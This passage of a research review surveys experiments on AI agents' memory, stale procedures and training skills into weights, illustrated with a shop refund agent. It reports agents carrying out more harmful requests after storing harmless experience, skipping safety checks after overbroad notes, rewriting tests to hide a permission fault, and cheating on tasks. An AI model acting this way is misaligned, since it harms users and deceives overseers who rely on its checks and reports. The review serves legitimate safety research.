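| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
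| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but usually accepted the same fact when a request assumed it. Customers often make such requests. Someone who writes "since you refund anything under $50, please send me my $35" is repeating the old policy, perhaps innocently, and an agent with the same tendency would accept it.

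Models also did worse when the new information concerned a different fact from the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly when the old and new messages were about the same thing, such as where the user lives. It answered 69% correctly when it had to infer that a change in one thing, such as the user's health, affected another, such as the commute. A refund agent has to make the same kind of inference when the shop announces a campaign against fraud without mentioning small refunds.

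Chao and colleagues tested five separate memory systems, all built on GPT-4o mini, and only one clearly outperformed the model by itself. That system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 67.8% of the ordinary requests, but in 78.6% of those cases it still gave a wrong answer. It had kept the old memory alongside the new one without determining which was current. A prototype that determines this whenever new information arrives scored 68.0% with the same model.

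Some of the scoring may be too strict. For example, a person with a broken leg may still want their bike maintained. In another scenario, the assistant is supposed to infer from a scorpion in a boot and constant dry heat that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be traveling. The benchmark also tests stored facts about people, not stored procedures. It shows that models often fail to revise what they remember, but it doesn't measure how often an outdated procedure leads to a wrong action.

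### Websites that change their layout

Web agents depend on details that change often, such as where a site puts its search box. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, most of them based on designs from different periods of the web. The content and the tasks stayed the same, so any difference in results comes from the interface. They trained small models on records of successful runs and tested them on every version. The table gives the success rates of one of these models, Qwen-3 4B, as percentages.

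| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest version of the site barely helped on that version, and it roughly halved the success rate on version 5, which imitates today's websites, compared with no training. Training on five versions helped even on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. Some of that benefit may come from having more examples, since Ishmam and Marino found that the results of this kind of training keep improving as examples are added.

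Plans lasted better than recorded actions. To collect the training records, people refined a plan for each task on only one version of the site and left out any detail specific to that version. A stronger agent then followed the plans on all the versions and succeeded on 757 of 768 tasks. That rate overstates how well the plans worked, because the agent also received the expected answers. But the approach makes sense, because the agent can keep the general plan and work out again where to click.

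A general plan offers no such protection when the rules change, because a plan with the old $50 limit will run smoothly on any version of the shop's website.

### When an outdated procedure does no harm

Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, tested a stored procedure from a *TimeWarp* shopping task and found no sign that it misled the model, even when it no longer suited the task. The procedure was to search for each type of product, find the cheapest valid item and add up the prices. Cao distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse:

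- A mismatch means that the procedure doesn't suit the task, whatever the agent does with it.
- An observable error means that the agent's answer is wrong.
- A memory-caused error means that the agent gave a wrong answer because of the procedure. Testing for this requires, among other things, a comparison with an agent that doesn't have the procedure.

In an early trial, a model had to buy four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers as cheaply as possible. The lowest possible total was $20.00, which the model found without a stored procedure. With the original procedure, and also with a version adapted to the task's format, it arrived at $36.80 because it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20. Both procedures included the instruction to take the cheapest valid item, so following either one wouldn't have led to that choice. Another 18 runs on related tasks showed no recurring pattern,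 and the cause remains unknown.

Cao then designed four kinds of mismatch, each with a specific error that would suggest the model was following the old procedure:

- The task asked for several packs of each product, but the original procedure didn't mention quantities. The predicted error was to add up single prices, for a total of $5 instead of $17.
- The task supplied all the products and prices, but the procedure said to search for them. The predicted errors included asking for an unnecessary search.
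- The task offered a discount on one pair of products. Buying the cheapest item of each type cost $8, while the discounted pair cost $7.
- The task offered a similar discount, but in one version the model had to combine a general rule with labels on the products to find out which pair qualified.

Each kind had two tasks, and the model attempted each task once under each of four conditions: with the original procedure, a paraphrase of it, the adapted version, and no procedure. All 32 runs used the same small model, Qwen3 8B. None of the predicted errors appeared.

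At most 18 of these 32 runs could have revealed a problem, because eight had no stored procedure and six used one on control tasks, where adding up the cheapest prices was still correct. If an outdated procedure caused an error one time in ten, 18 independent runs would still produce no errors about 15% of the time ($0.9^{18}$). The runs also used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's answers, so they don't measure how often the model would make a mistake under ordinary settings.

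In every task, the prompt was short and contained all the current facts. Cao suggests this may be why the mismatches did no harm, and proposes a next test in which the facts are harder to reach. The experiment did not test long tasks in which small errors can build up, prompts with several competing memories, or other models.

The *STALE* results fit Cao's suggestion, because the new information in that experiment was also in the prompt but was only implied and appeared among many other conversations. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments used different models and kinds of memory. A direct test could give an agent the old $50 refund rule and vary only where the new $20 limit appears: next to the customer's request, deep in a long policy document, or in a file that the agent has to decide to open. Testing a second agent without the old rule under the same three conditions would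 separate errors caused by the rule from errors the agent would have made anyway. The last condition is closest to the shop's problem, because the shop's agent no longer opens the policy document.

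## Experiments on memory that spreads errors and weakens refusals

An agent's stored decisions can also do harm when nothing outside the agent has changed. Even if the shop's refund limit stays at $50, the agent may misread the policy once and store the mistake, or fill its memory with hundreds of harmless cases in which it did what a customer asked. Experiments published since 2025 show that such mistakes can spread, and that the harmless cases can make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request.

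Xiong and colleagues studied how mistakes spread in three agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieved the most similar past tasks from its memory, along with what it had done. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. An agent that does this repeats mistakes as readily as good solutions, and if it also stores the repeated mistake, a later search can return two wrong records instead of one.

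The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. With the strictest rule, the hospital agent kept fewer than half as many records as when it stored everything, and got about three times as many answers right. Filtering by a language model's approval was less effective, and the driving agent did worse with it than with its original memory, which held only correct examples.

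Xiong and colleagues then gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. When the agent using its own paths stored every run, or every run a model approved, it fell further and further behind the corrected version, which is consistent with errors building on earlier errors. Under the strictest storage rule, it gradually caught up.

Deleting records that have led to poor results can raise or lower an agent's accuracy, depending on how the results are judged. When Xiong and colleagues judged them against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on a network-attack task from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes discarded useful records.

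Few deployed agents have a list of correct answers to check against. Most of these experiments also used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, but newer models have similar trouble. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which four models managed their own notes inside a coding agent. Their accuracy rose above its level without memory, then declined. By step 400, GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was doing worse than it did without memory.

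### Why deleting a faulty rule may not remove it

Many agents store rules as well as records of what they did. Wang and colleagues, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule can come back after somebody deletes it, which they call error reproduction. In the shop, it could happen like this:

1. The agent misses a clause that applies the $50 limit only to faulty goods, and stores the rule "approve any refund under $50".
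2. It follows the rule and refunds several customers who simply changed their minds. Its records now show these refunds going through without trouble.
3. A manager finds the rule and deletes it, but leaves the records.
4. The agent reviews its records for lessons, sees that it has always paid small refunds whatever the reason, and writes the same rule again.

Wang and colleagues break the risk in step 4 into three parts. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent draws its lesson from records that a faulty rule influenced, $\alpha$ the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the chance that the system stores it. The chance that a faulty rule returns in this way is:

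$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

If these are 40%, 50% and 80%, the rule has a 16% chance of returning each time the agent reviews its records. If nothing else changes, the chance that it returns at least once in five reviews is $1 - 0.84^5$, or about 58%. Deleting the rule doesn't change the records it has already influenced, so $q$ falls only as new records outnumber them. Excluding those records would bring $q$ to zero, but the system would have to log which rules were in the prompt when the agent made each record.

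The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules drawn from records influenced by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But task difficulty could also explain this. If an agent retrieves some rules mainly for hard tasks and draws new rules from those same tasks, both sets can look harmful even if the old rules didn't make the new ones worse. Wang and colleagues also don't have the group sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

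They tested the immediate effect of faulty rules more directly on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Compared with having no rules, incorrect rules led to about one more failed task, so this test shows the benefit of correct rules much more clearly than the harm of incorrect ones.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair memories derived from a bad one. They also found few tests of whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

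### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores what happened but never the lessons it draws. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and chooses how to use them. It can read them as they are, derive either a pattern of actions or a broader plan from the successes, or write warnings based on the failures. It then does the task, stores the new record and discards any guidance it derived.

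The agent chooses between these options based on how each one did on similar tasks. A success counts as 1, or 0.95 if the option needed an extra call to the model to write guidance. Options the agent has seldom tried on such tasks get a bonus, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

Wang and colleagues compared this with three ordinary kinds of memory. They tested three models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent learned from 500 training attempts and then faced tasks it hadn't seen. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

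| What the agent kept | Success rate | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Rules drawn from records | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |

With Gemma, the new design scored lower on science experiments than an agent that kept both records and rules (54.1% against 56.3%), and slightly lower on household chores than an older method called Reflexion (97.3% against 98.0%). Both differences are small enough to be chance. The new design also makes only slightly fewer model calls, and a call that includes several long records can use more tokens than one that includes a short rule.

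Discarding the guidance seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues changed the design to store its guidance for later use, Llama-4-Scout's success on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Adding stored rules to the new design reduced success on the shopping tasks from 56% to 44%, even though a stronger model, GPT-5.5, had vetted the rules. The same vetting did help an agent that relied entirely on stored rules.

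These experiments measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it acts safely. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that errors can still carry over in one way under this design, because temporary guidance affects the agent's actions and the agent keeps a record of those actions. The shop's agent would start Tuesday without Monday's faulty rule, but its records would still list Monday's wrong refund as a success.

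### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that an agent can become less safe even when it stores only experience from harmless tasks. They used Agent Workflow Memory to give seven models a memory of ordinary web tasks or household chores, without changing the models' weights. They then asked the agents to do harmful things, such as commit fraud through a browser or create a fire hazard in a simulated home.

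The table shows each agent's attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests it carried out) before and after it received the memory. BrowserART has 100 requests, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657, and the household test, SafeAgentBench, has 269.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
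| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Claude's rise on BrowserART is only six requests, which by itself could be chance. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Although the comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share models and requests, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

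Zhao and colleagues also used ReasoningBank to test agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In one run of more than 800 steps, the attack success rate for Qwen3 32B on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come early, with a slow rise afterwards.

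#### Is it the content or just a longer prompt?

Language models can behave worse just because their prompt is longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the stored experience and padded the agent's instructions to the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memory, 51% with memory and 38% with padding instead. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

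Length alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. The padding wasn't entirely neutral, though, because it restated and elaborated the agent's instructions, including any safety requirements, which could have made the agent more careful. In the household test, Claude's rate with padding was 26.8%, below the 30.1% it had with no memory. A stricter control would fill the same space with stored experience unrelated to completing tasks.

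Retrieving more experience made the agents less safe. In the household test, Qwen3 14B carried out more harmful requests when it retrieved seven or nine items per task than when it retrieved one or three, even though each item was harmless by itself. A developer who has an agent retrieve more items to improve its work may therefore also weaken its refusals.

#### What the agents learned from harmless tasks

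Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns from stored experience how to complete tasks, but rarely when to refrain from acting. Three paid annotators examined cases in which an agent had responded safely without memory and unsafely with it. In one case, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a note about activating key components such as lighting, applied it to the candle, and planned to shut the burning candle in the cabinet. In another, a general note about following a sequence of steps helped an agent plan to break a window.

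In 18 to 39% of the cases in the household test, depending on the model, the stored experience mainly helped the agent produce its plan in the required format, where a formatting failure had previously kept it from completing the task. These agents became more competent and may never have been refusing, so the rise in attack success overstates how far refusals weakened. The overstatement is smaller on BrowserART, where formatting explained at most 17% of the cases.

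Storing agents' refusals might help if they otherwise learn too little about refusing. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful requests to the harmless experience. Attack success kept rising when the agent had carried out the added requests, but rose much less when it had refused all or some of them. In those two cases, the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse those as well.

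Experience-following would predict this, since a harmless request often resembles a harmful one. If the shop's agent stored its refusals of fraudulent claims for cracked lamps, an honest customer's claim for a cracked lamp would closely match those records. To avoid refusing honest claims, the agent would need to record the reason for each refusal, such as a photo that the customer had used in an earlier claim.

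#### How reliable are the scores?

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response in Zhao and colleagues' tests was unsafe. They note that such scores correlate strongly with human ones. A judge that is always slightly too strict or too lenient would affect the scores with and without memory about equally. A judge influenced by writing style would distort the comparison more, because an agent with memory may write longer and better organized plans, which might look more like compliance. The models in the tests are also old by late 2026 standards, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

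The judge used in *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) agreed with people on about 91% of 855 cases. Since a judge can disagree with people on about one case in eleven, a rise of a few percentage points in any single comparison deserves little weight.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also show why tracking an agent's safety record over time can be misleading. They ran an email assistant with memory on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, an energy company then nearing collapse. Its safety violations increased over the months, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails, they froze the memory at several points and tested each version on the same requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the assistant was unsafe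 with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from a stored item.

With this method, violations still increased as harmless memories accumulated. In one example, a medical assistant answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's file. The count doesn't subtract cases in which memory made the assistant safer, so it shows that memory can cause violations but doesn't measure its net effect. The main stress test also used requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, so its rates don't show how often such violations would happen in ordinary use.

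Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents with access to files and passwords. They put unique strings of characters in the files that held the passwords, then searched everything the agents wrote for those strings. This method shows whether a password leaked without needing a judge, but it cannot detect the many kinds of harm that leave no such trace.

### Reusing whatever past users rewarded

Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in refusals in a coding agent that used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that might help it later. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful software before the three rounds and 54.4% afterwards, when its prompt included the strategies. Its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. That rise understates how much more willing the agent had become, because it neither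 refused nor successfully carried out the remaining 25% of requests. This is one model on one benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues' smaller increases are probably a better guide to the typical effect.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its experience. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In a medical case, the history favored reassuring the patient. When the next patient said they had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested deep breathing. In customer service, an agent that had earned good ratings for refunds might offer one to a customer who hadn't asked for it.

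In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the action that had earned high ratings over the one that served the user or the business. Without the history, none of the seven models tested ever did so. Both a person and a language model checked the responses, so the results depend less on an automated judge. The cases show how models respond to a misleading record of success, but because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories, they don't show how often a deployed agent would build up such a record.

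One simple remedy tested was to tell the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. In the coding test, this cut attack success from 20.6% to 13.1% and raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the 40 cases, it cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. So part of the problem is that agents treat a record of what worked as an instruction to do it again, but telling them not to removes less than half of the effect.

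### Notes that go further than the user did

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested more recent models, mostly Anthropic's Claude. They distinguish two ways a harmless interaction can lead to harm. An agent can write a note that covers more situations than the user had in mind, or apply an accurate note to a situation outside its scope. Suppose a user lets an agent act without checking when it tidies up files, and the agent writes only "act without checking". If only one in five later tasks is tidying up files, an agent that follows the note exactly will also skip its checks in the other four.

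In the main experiment, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. In a new session, the agent then received a high-stakes task, such as changing the account details for a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task.

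Some of these agents may have been obeying the user, whose words could reasonably mean that the agent should stop asking in general. But this doesn't explain all the results, because the agents also skipped checks they could have run without disturbing anyone, which no user had told them to do. And when a user said only to "prioritize speed here", just 32 of 575 notes limited this to the task at hand.

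On a five-level scale of permission, 93% of the notes about confirmation recorded broader permission than the user had given. But the broadest notes didn't consistently lead to the most unsafe actions, so reading the notes wouldn't be enough to find the dangerous ones.

In another experiment, agents worked on small programs that they couldn't edit. The programs were correct but their tests were out of date, so the right fix was to update the tests. The agents wrote notes on what they had learned. Liang and colleagues then gave them faulty programs with correct tests, where the right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. In one of these programs, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Agents with notes from ten earlier repairs hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 runs without notes. Most of them rewrote the test to expect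 the wrong answer, so a later fix to the program would fail the test and look like a mistake.

A program checked whether the altered test could still detect the fault, so these results don't depend on a language model's opinion. They are also relevant to Wang and colleagues' proposal to keep records and discard the lessons. Sonnet 5 hid faults in 82% of runs when it had its own notes, but in only 1% when it had the full transcripts of the same repairs. But transcripts weren't always safer. When an agent had to apply a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, one of which was harmful, some models skipped the check about as often with transcripts as with notes.

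More capable models weren't reliably safer. Liang and colleagues gave the agents their notes from the honest repairs, then tested them on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while the older Sonnet 4.6's rose by 4 points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. But Fable 5 was vulnerable to notes made after users complained that earlier feedback had let errors through. With those notes, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them.

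## Experiments on training a reasoned procedure into a model's weights

Developers can also train a procedure into the model itself, so that the agent no longer needs a note or a skill file.

Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues define internalization precisely in *Learning through Internalization*. They start with a model $h_\theta$ and a slow program $P$ that calls the model many times, for instance to write out a chain of reasoning and arrive at an answer. A version of the model with new weights, $\theta'$, internalizes that program if it is faster and gives the same answer to every input $x$:

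$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Partial evaluation gives a similar guarantee by construction, but ordinary training doesn't, because it only adjusts the weights until the answers match on examples. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore add a looser definition, which only requires the fast and slow programs to have nearly the same average error on inputs from a particular source. This allows serious mistakes on rare inputs. If gift cards make up 1% of a shop's refund requests, a model that gets every one of them wrong but matches the original reasoning on the rest has an average error at most one percentage point higher.

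AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned by training its network to match the moves that a lengthy tree search had chosen. Yu, Xu and colleagues' *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) is an early example of this approach with large language models. It trains a model to directly give the answers it had reached through long reasoning, with mixed results on harder problems.

### Removing the reasoning one step at a time

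To see what a model loses, Tsilivis and colleagues used a task with a simple rule. A modular counter adds up numbers and starts again from zero when it reaches a limit $n$. If its state is $q_t$ and the next input is $\sigma_{t+1}$, then:

$$q_{t+1} = (q_t + \sigma_{t+1}) \bmod n$$

Suppose $n$ is 3, the counter starts at 0, and the inputs are 2, 1, 2 and 2. The states are then 2, 0, 2 and 1, so the answer is 1. At first, the training examples show all four states, and the model learns to write them out. The next examples leave out the first state, so the model has to go straight from the inputs to 0, 2 and 1. Later examples show only 2 and 1, and the last ones show only the answer. Deng and colleagues introduced this method for arithmetic in 2024.

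The experiments used 15 to 25 inputs per sequence and small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Models that saw only the final answers from the start never learned the task, while models that wrote out every state learned it easily, including on unfamiliar inputs. Removing the states one at a time often produced a model that answered directly with over 95% accuracy, though many runs ended up no better than guessing. The successful models hadn't memorized the answers, since each trained on 6.4 million sequences out of about 850 billion possible with 25 inputs and $n = 3$.

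The order of removal mattered too. In a comparison on three counters, removing states from the beginning worked in about a third of runs, while removing them from the end never worked.

However, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as training removed more states. These inputs contained the same numbers in sequences of the same length, but larger numbers were more common. With $n = 3$, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 each made up a third of the training inputs, whereas 2 made up 64% of the unfamiliar ones and 0 only 4%. The rule for adding them was unchanged. Runs that succeeded on familiar inputs often failed on these, so by the strict definition the models hadn't internalized the procedure.

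Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts. A network with a few layers can't carry out 25 additions one after another, so it has to combine many inputs at once. For example, it might add up all the numbers and learn which remainder goes with each total. The totals average 25 in training and 40 in the unfamiliar sequences. Fewer than one training sequence in 5,000 reaches 40, so a model that relied on totals would have had little practice with totals that high. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't establish how the networks computed their answers.

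The loss isn't inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model can internalize a related task exactly, for every possible input, although that model has the basic operation built in and an ordinary network has to learn it. They also found that mixing examples with different amounts of reasoning throughout training, and including a marker for the desired answer length, partly remedies the loss in ordinary networks. The model trained this way could answer directly or write out every state, and it did better on unfamiliar inputs when it wrote out the states. Models trained by gradually removing the reasoning didn't recover in this way.

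A shop could have the same problem without changing its refund policy. If a model learned to handle refunds from a year of ordinary requests, many large orders in a holiday season could lead it to make mistakes that the original reasoning would have avoided. A guard that only compares the current policy with the old one would miss these mistakes.

### When more training breaks a habit, and when it strengthens it

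Developers can try to correct a trained-in procedure with more training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Ruben Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied when this works. They built a text game in which they could calculate what an ideal player would do.

In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt returns "nothing", so a single failure with the key may be bad luck.

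If $\nu$ is the chance that the lock has changed before the player tries anything, then after the key has failed $k$ times the chance is:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. With $\nu$ at 5%, the belief $\pi$ that the lock has changed rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On a player's last attempt, the key would succeed with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the player should switch to the hammer once $\pi$ passes about 44%. After two failures, the key would succeed 35% of the time and the hammer 57%.

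Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a program that switched from a key to a hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. The models copied this behavior closely. Of the probability they gave the two tools, 22% was on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. The models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only getting out in time. The hammer's share fell to 10% after one failure, when switching was still the worse choice, and rose to 77% after two, when switching had become the better one. The training thus made the switch depend more on the number of failures, rather than simply strengthening the habit of using the key, which usually works.

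Training also made the models more decisive in the right direction when rules change 30% of the time, where a single failure is reason enough to switch. The hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%.

#### An action too rare to learn

The result changed when the models had seldom seen an early switch from the key to the hammer. Most of the original games now came from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, models learned to switch in 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs. When at most one in 232 was a switch, they learned to do so in none of 90 runs, and training cut the small probability that these models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

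This happens because the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores 0.75 above the average and the others score 0.25 below it. If all four fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds.

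The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning, those with 10 had about a one in ten chance, and those with 80 had about a nine in ten chance. This also explains why large groups did badly. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups can succeed, and only one run in ten learned to switch. When runs went through the same 400 problems eight times, all ten learned.

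An old habit that survives training may still change with more of it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. Two runs with the same settings could end differently, and a run usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. A developer who judges a correction by one training run could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion.

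These experiments used small models, with at most 85 million parameters, in a toy world. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and these training settings. With a lower learning rate, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also did a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when its prior link between obstacle and tool was weak and 74% of the time when the link was strong. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the training experiment.

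The shop's agent would have a harder time than the player in the game, because its payments still go through after the refund limit drops. Even if the developer adds a penalty for unauthorized refunds, so that training can reward asking staff, the agent has to ask sometimes for that reward to have any effect. If it asks about one $35 request in 100, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include one where it asks, and getting 35 such groups will take about 450 groups in total. If it asks about one in 10,000, it will take nearly 44,000 groups. An agent that has learned almost never to ask staff may therefore need demonstrations of asking before rewards can help.

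### Moving an agent's skills into its weights

Agents learn longer procedures than a choice between two tools. In the first stage of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, a model practices a task by ordinary reinforcement learning until it has a supply of successes. The rest of the method works like this:

1. The model writes short skills based on its own successful runs. Each has a condition for when it applies and a strategy to follow.
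2. The system runs the same tasks with and without the skills. It keeps skills that raise the average reward and retires those that keep lowering it.
3. The model trains without the skill text to take the actions it took when it had the text. This training uses only tasks where the skills helped, and gives more weight to actions that contributed more to success.
4. The system discards all the skill text.

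Before the third step, the model succeeded on 80.5% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, with the skill text and 71.9% without it. After the third step, it succeeded on 81.3% without the text. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the model succeeded on 93.0% of tasks, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary reinforcement learning method that He and colleagues built on.

The third step trains the model to copy actions without the reasoning that went with them. This keeps irrelevant language out of the training, but the model learns what to do without directly learning why. If a skill in the shop's library said to approve small refunds because the policy set a limit of $50, this training would reward the approval but not the reference to the policy.

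*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) also pairs runs with and without a skill, but while the skill still helps, it gives extra credit to successes without it and less to successes with it. As the gap in success between the two kinds of run closes, the system shows the skill less often, and for household chores it can eventually withdraw the skill altogether. The final model succeeded on 90.6% of household chores and 74.0% of shopping tasks without any skill text. SKILL0, the earlier system that also withdraws skill files gradually, reached 85.9% and 70.9%.

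The average obscures the new method's worse result on the simplest chore, picking up one object and putting it somewhere. It succeeded 88.5% of the time, while SKILL0 succeeded every time. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to weak signals on tasks the model already does well, which can lead the system to withdraw a skill too early, and a withdrawn skill never returns to training.

These scores show that a model can learn a useful procedure, but the tasks and rules were the same before and after training, so the scores don't show how the model would act if the procedure became outdated.

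#### Citing guidance that is no longer there

Many developers use a simpler method to train a skill into a model's weights. The model solves tasks with the skill in its prompt, then trains on its own transcripts with the skill removed from the prompt. The transcripts may still mention the skill. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote that it needed to create a file "according to the task guidance". Training on that sentence without the guidance teaches the model to cite a source that isn't in its prompt.

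When the skill stayed in the training prompt, at most 2.2% of test runs contained such references, compared with the 12.2 to 46.0% mentioned earlier. Telling the model not to mention the skill when writing the transcripts raised the share of transcripts with unsupported references from 38.9% to 51.9%. In some of them, the model cited that instruction.

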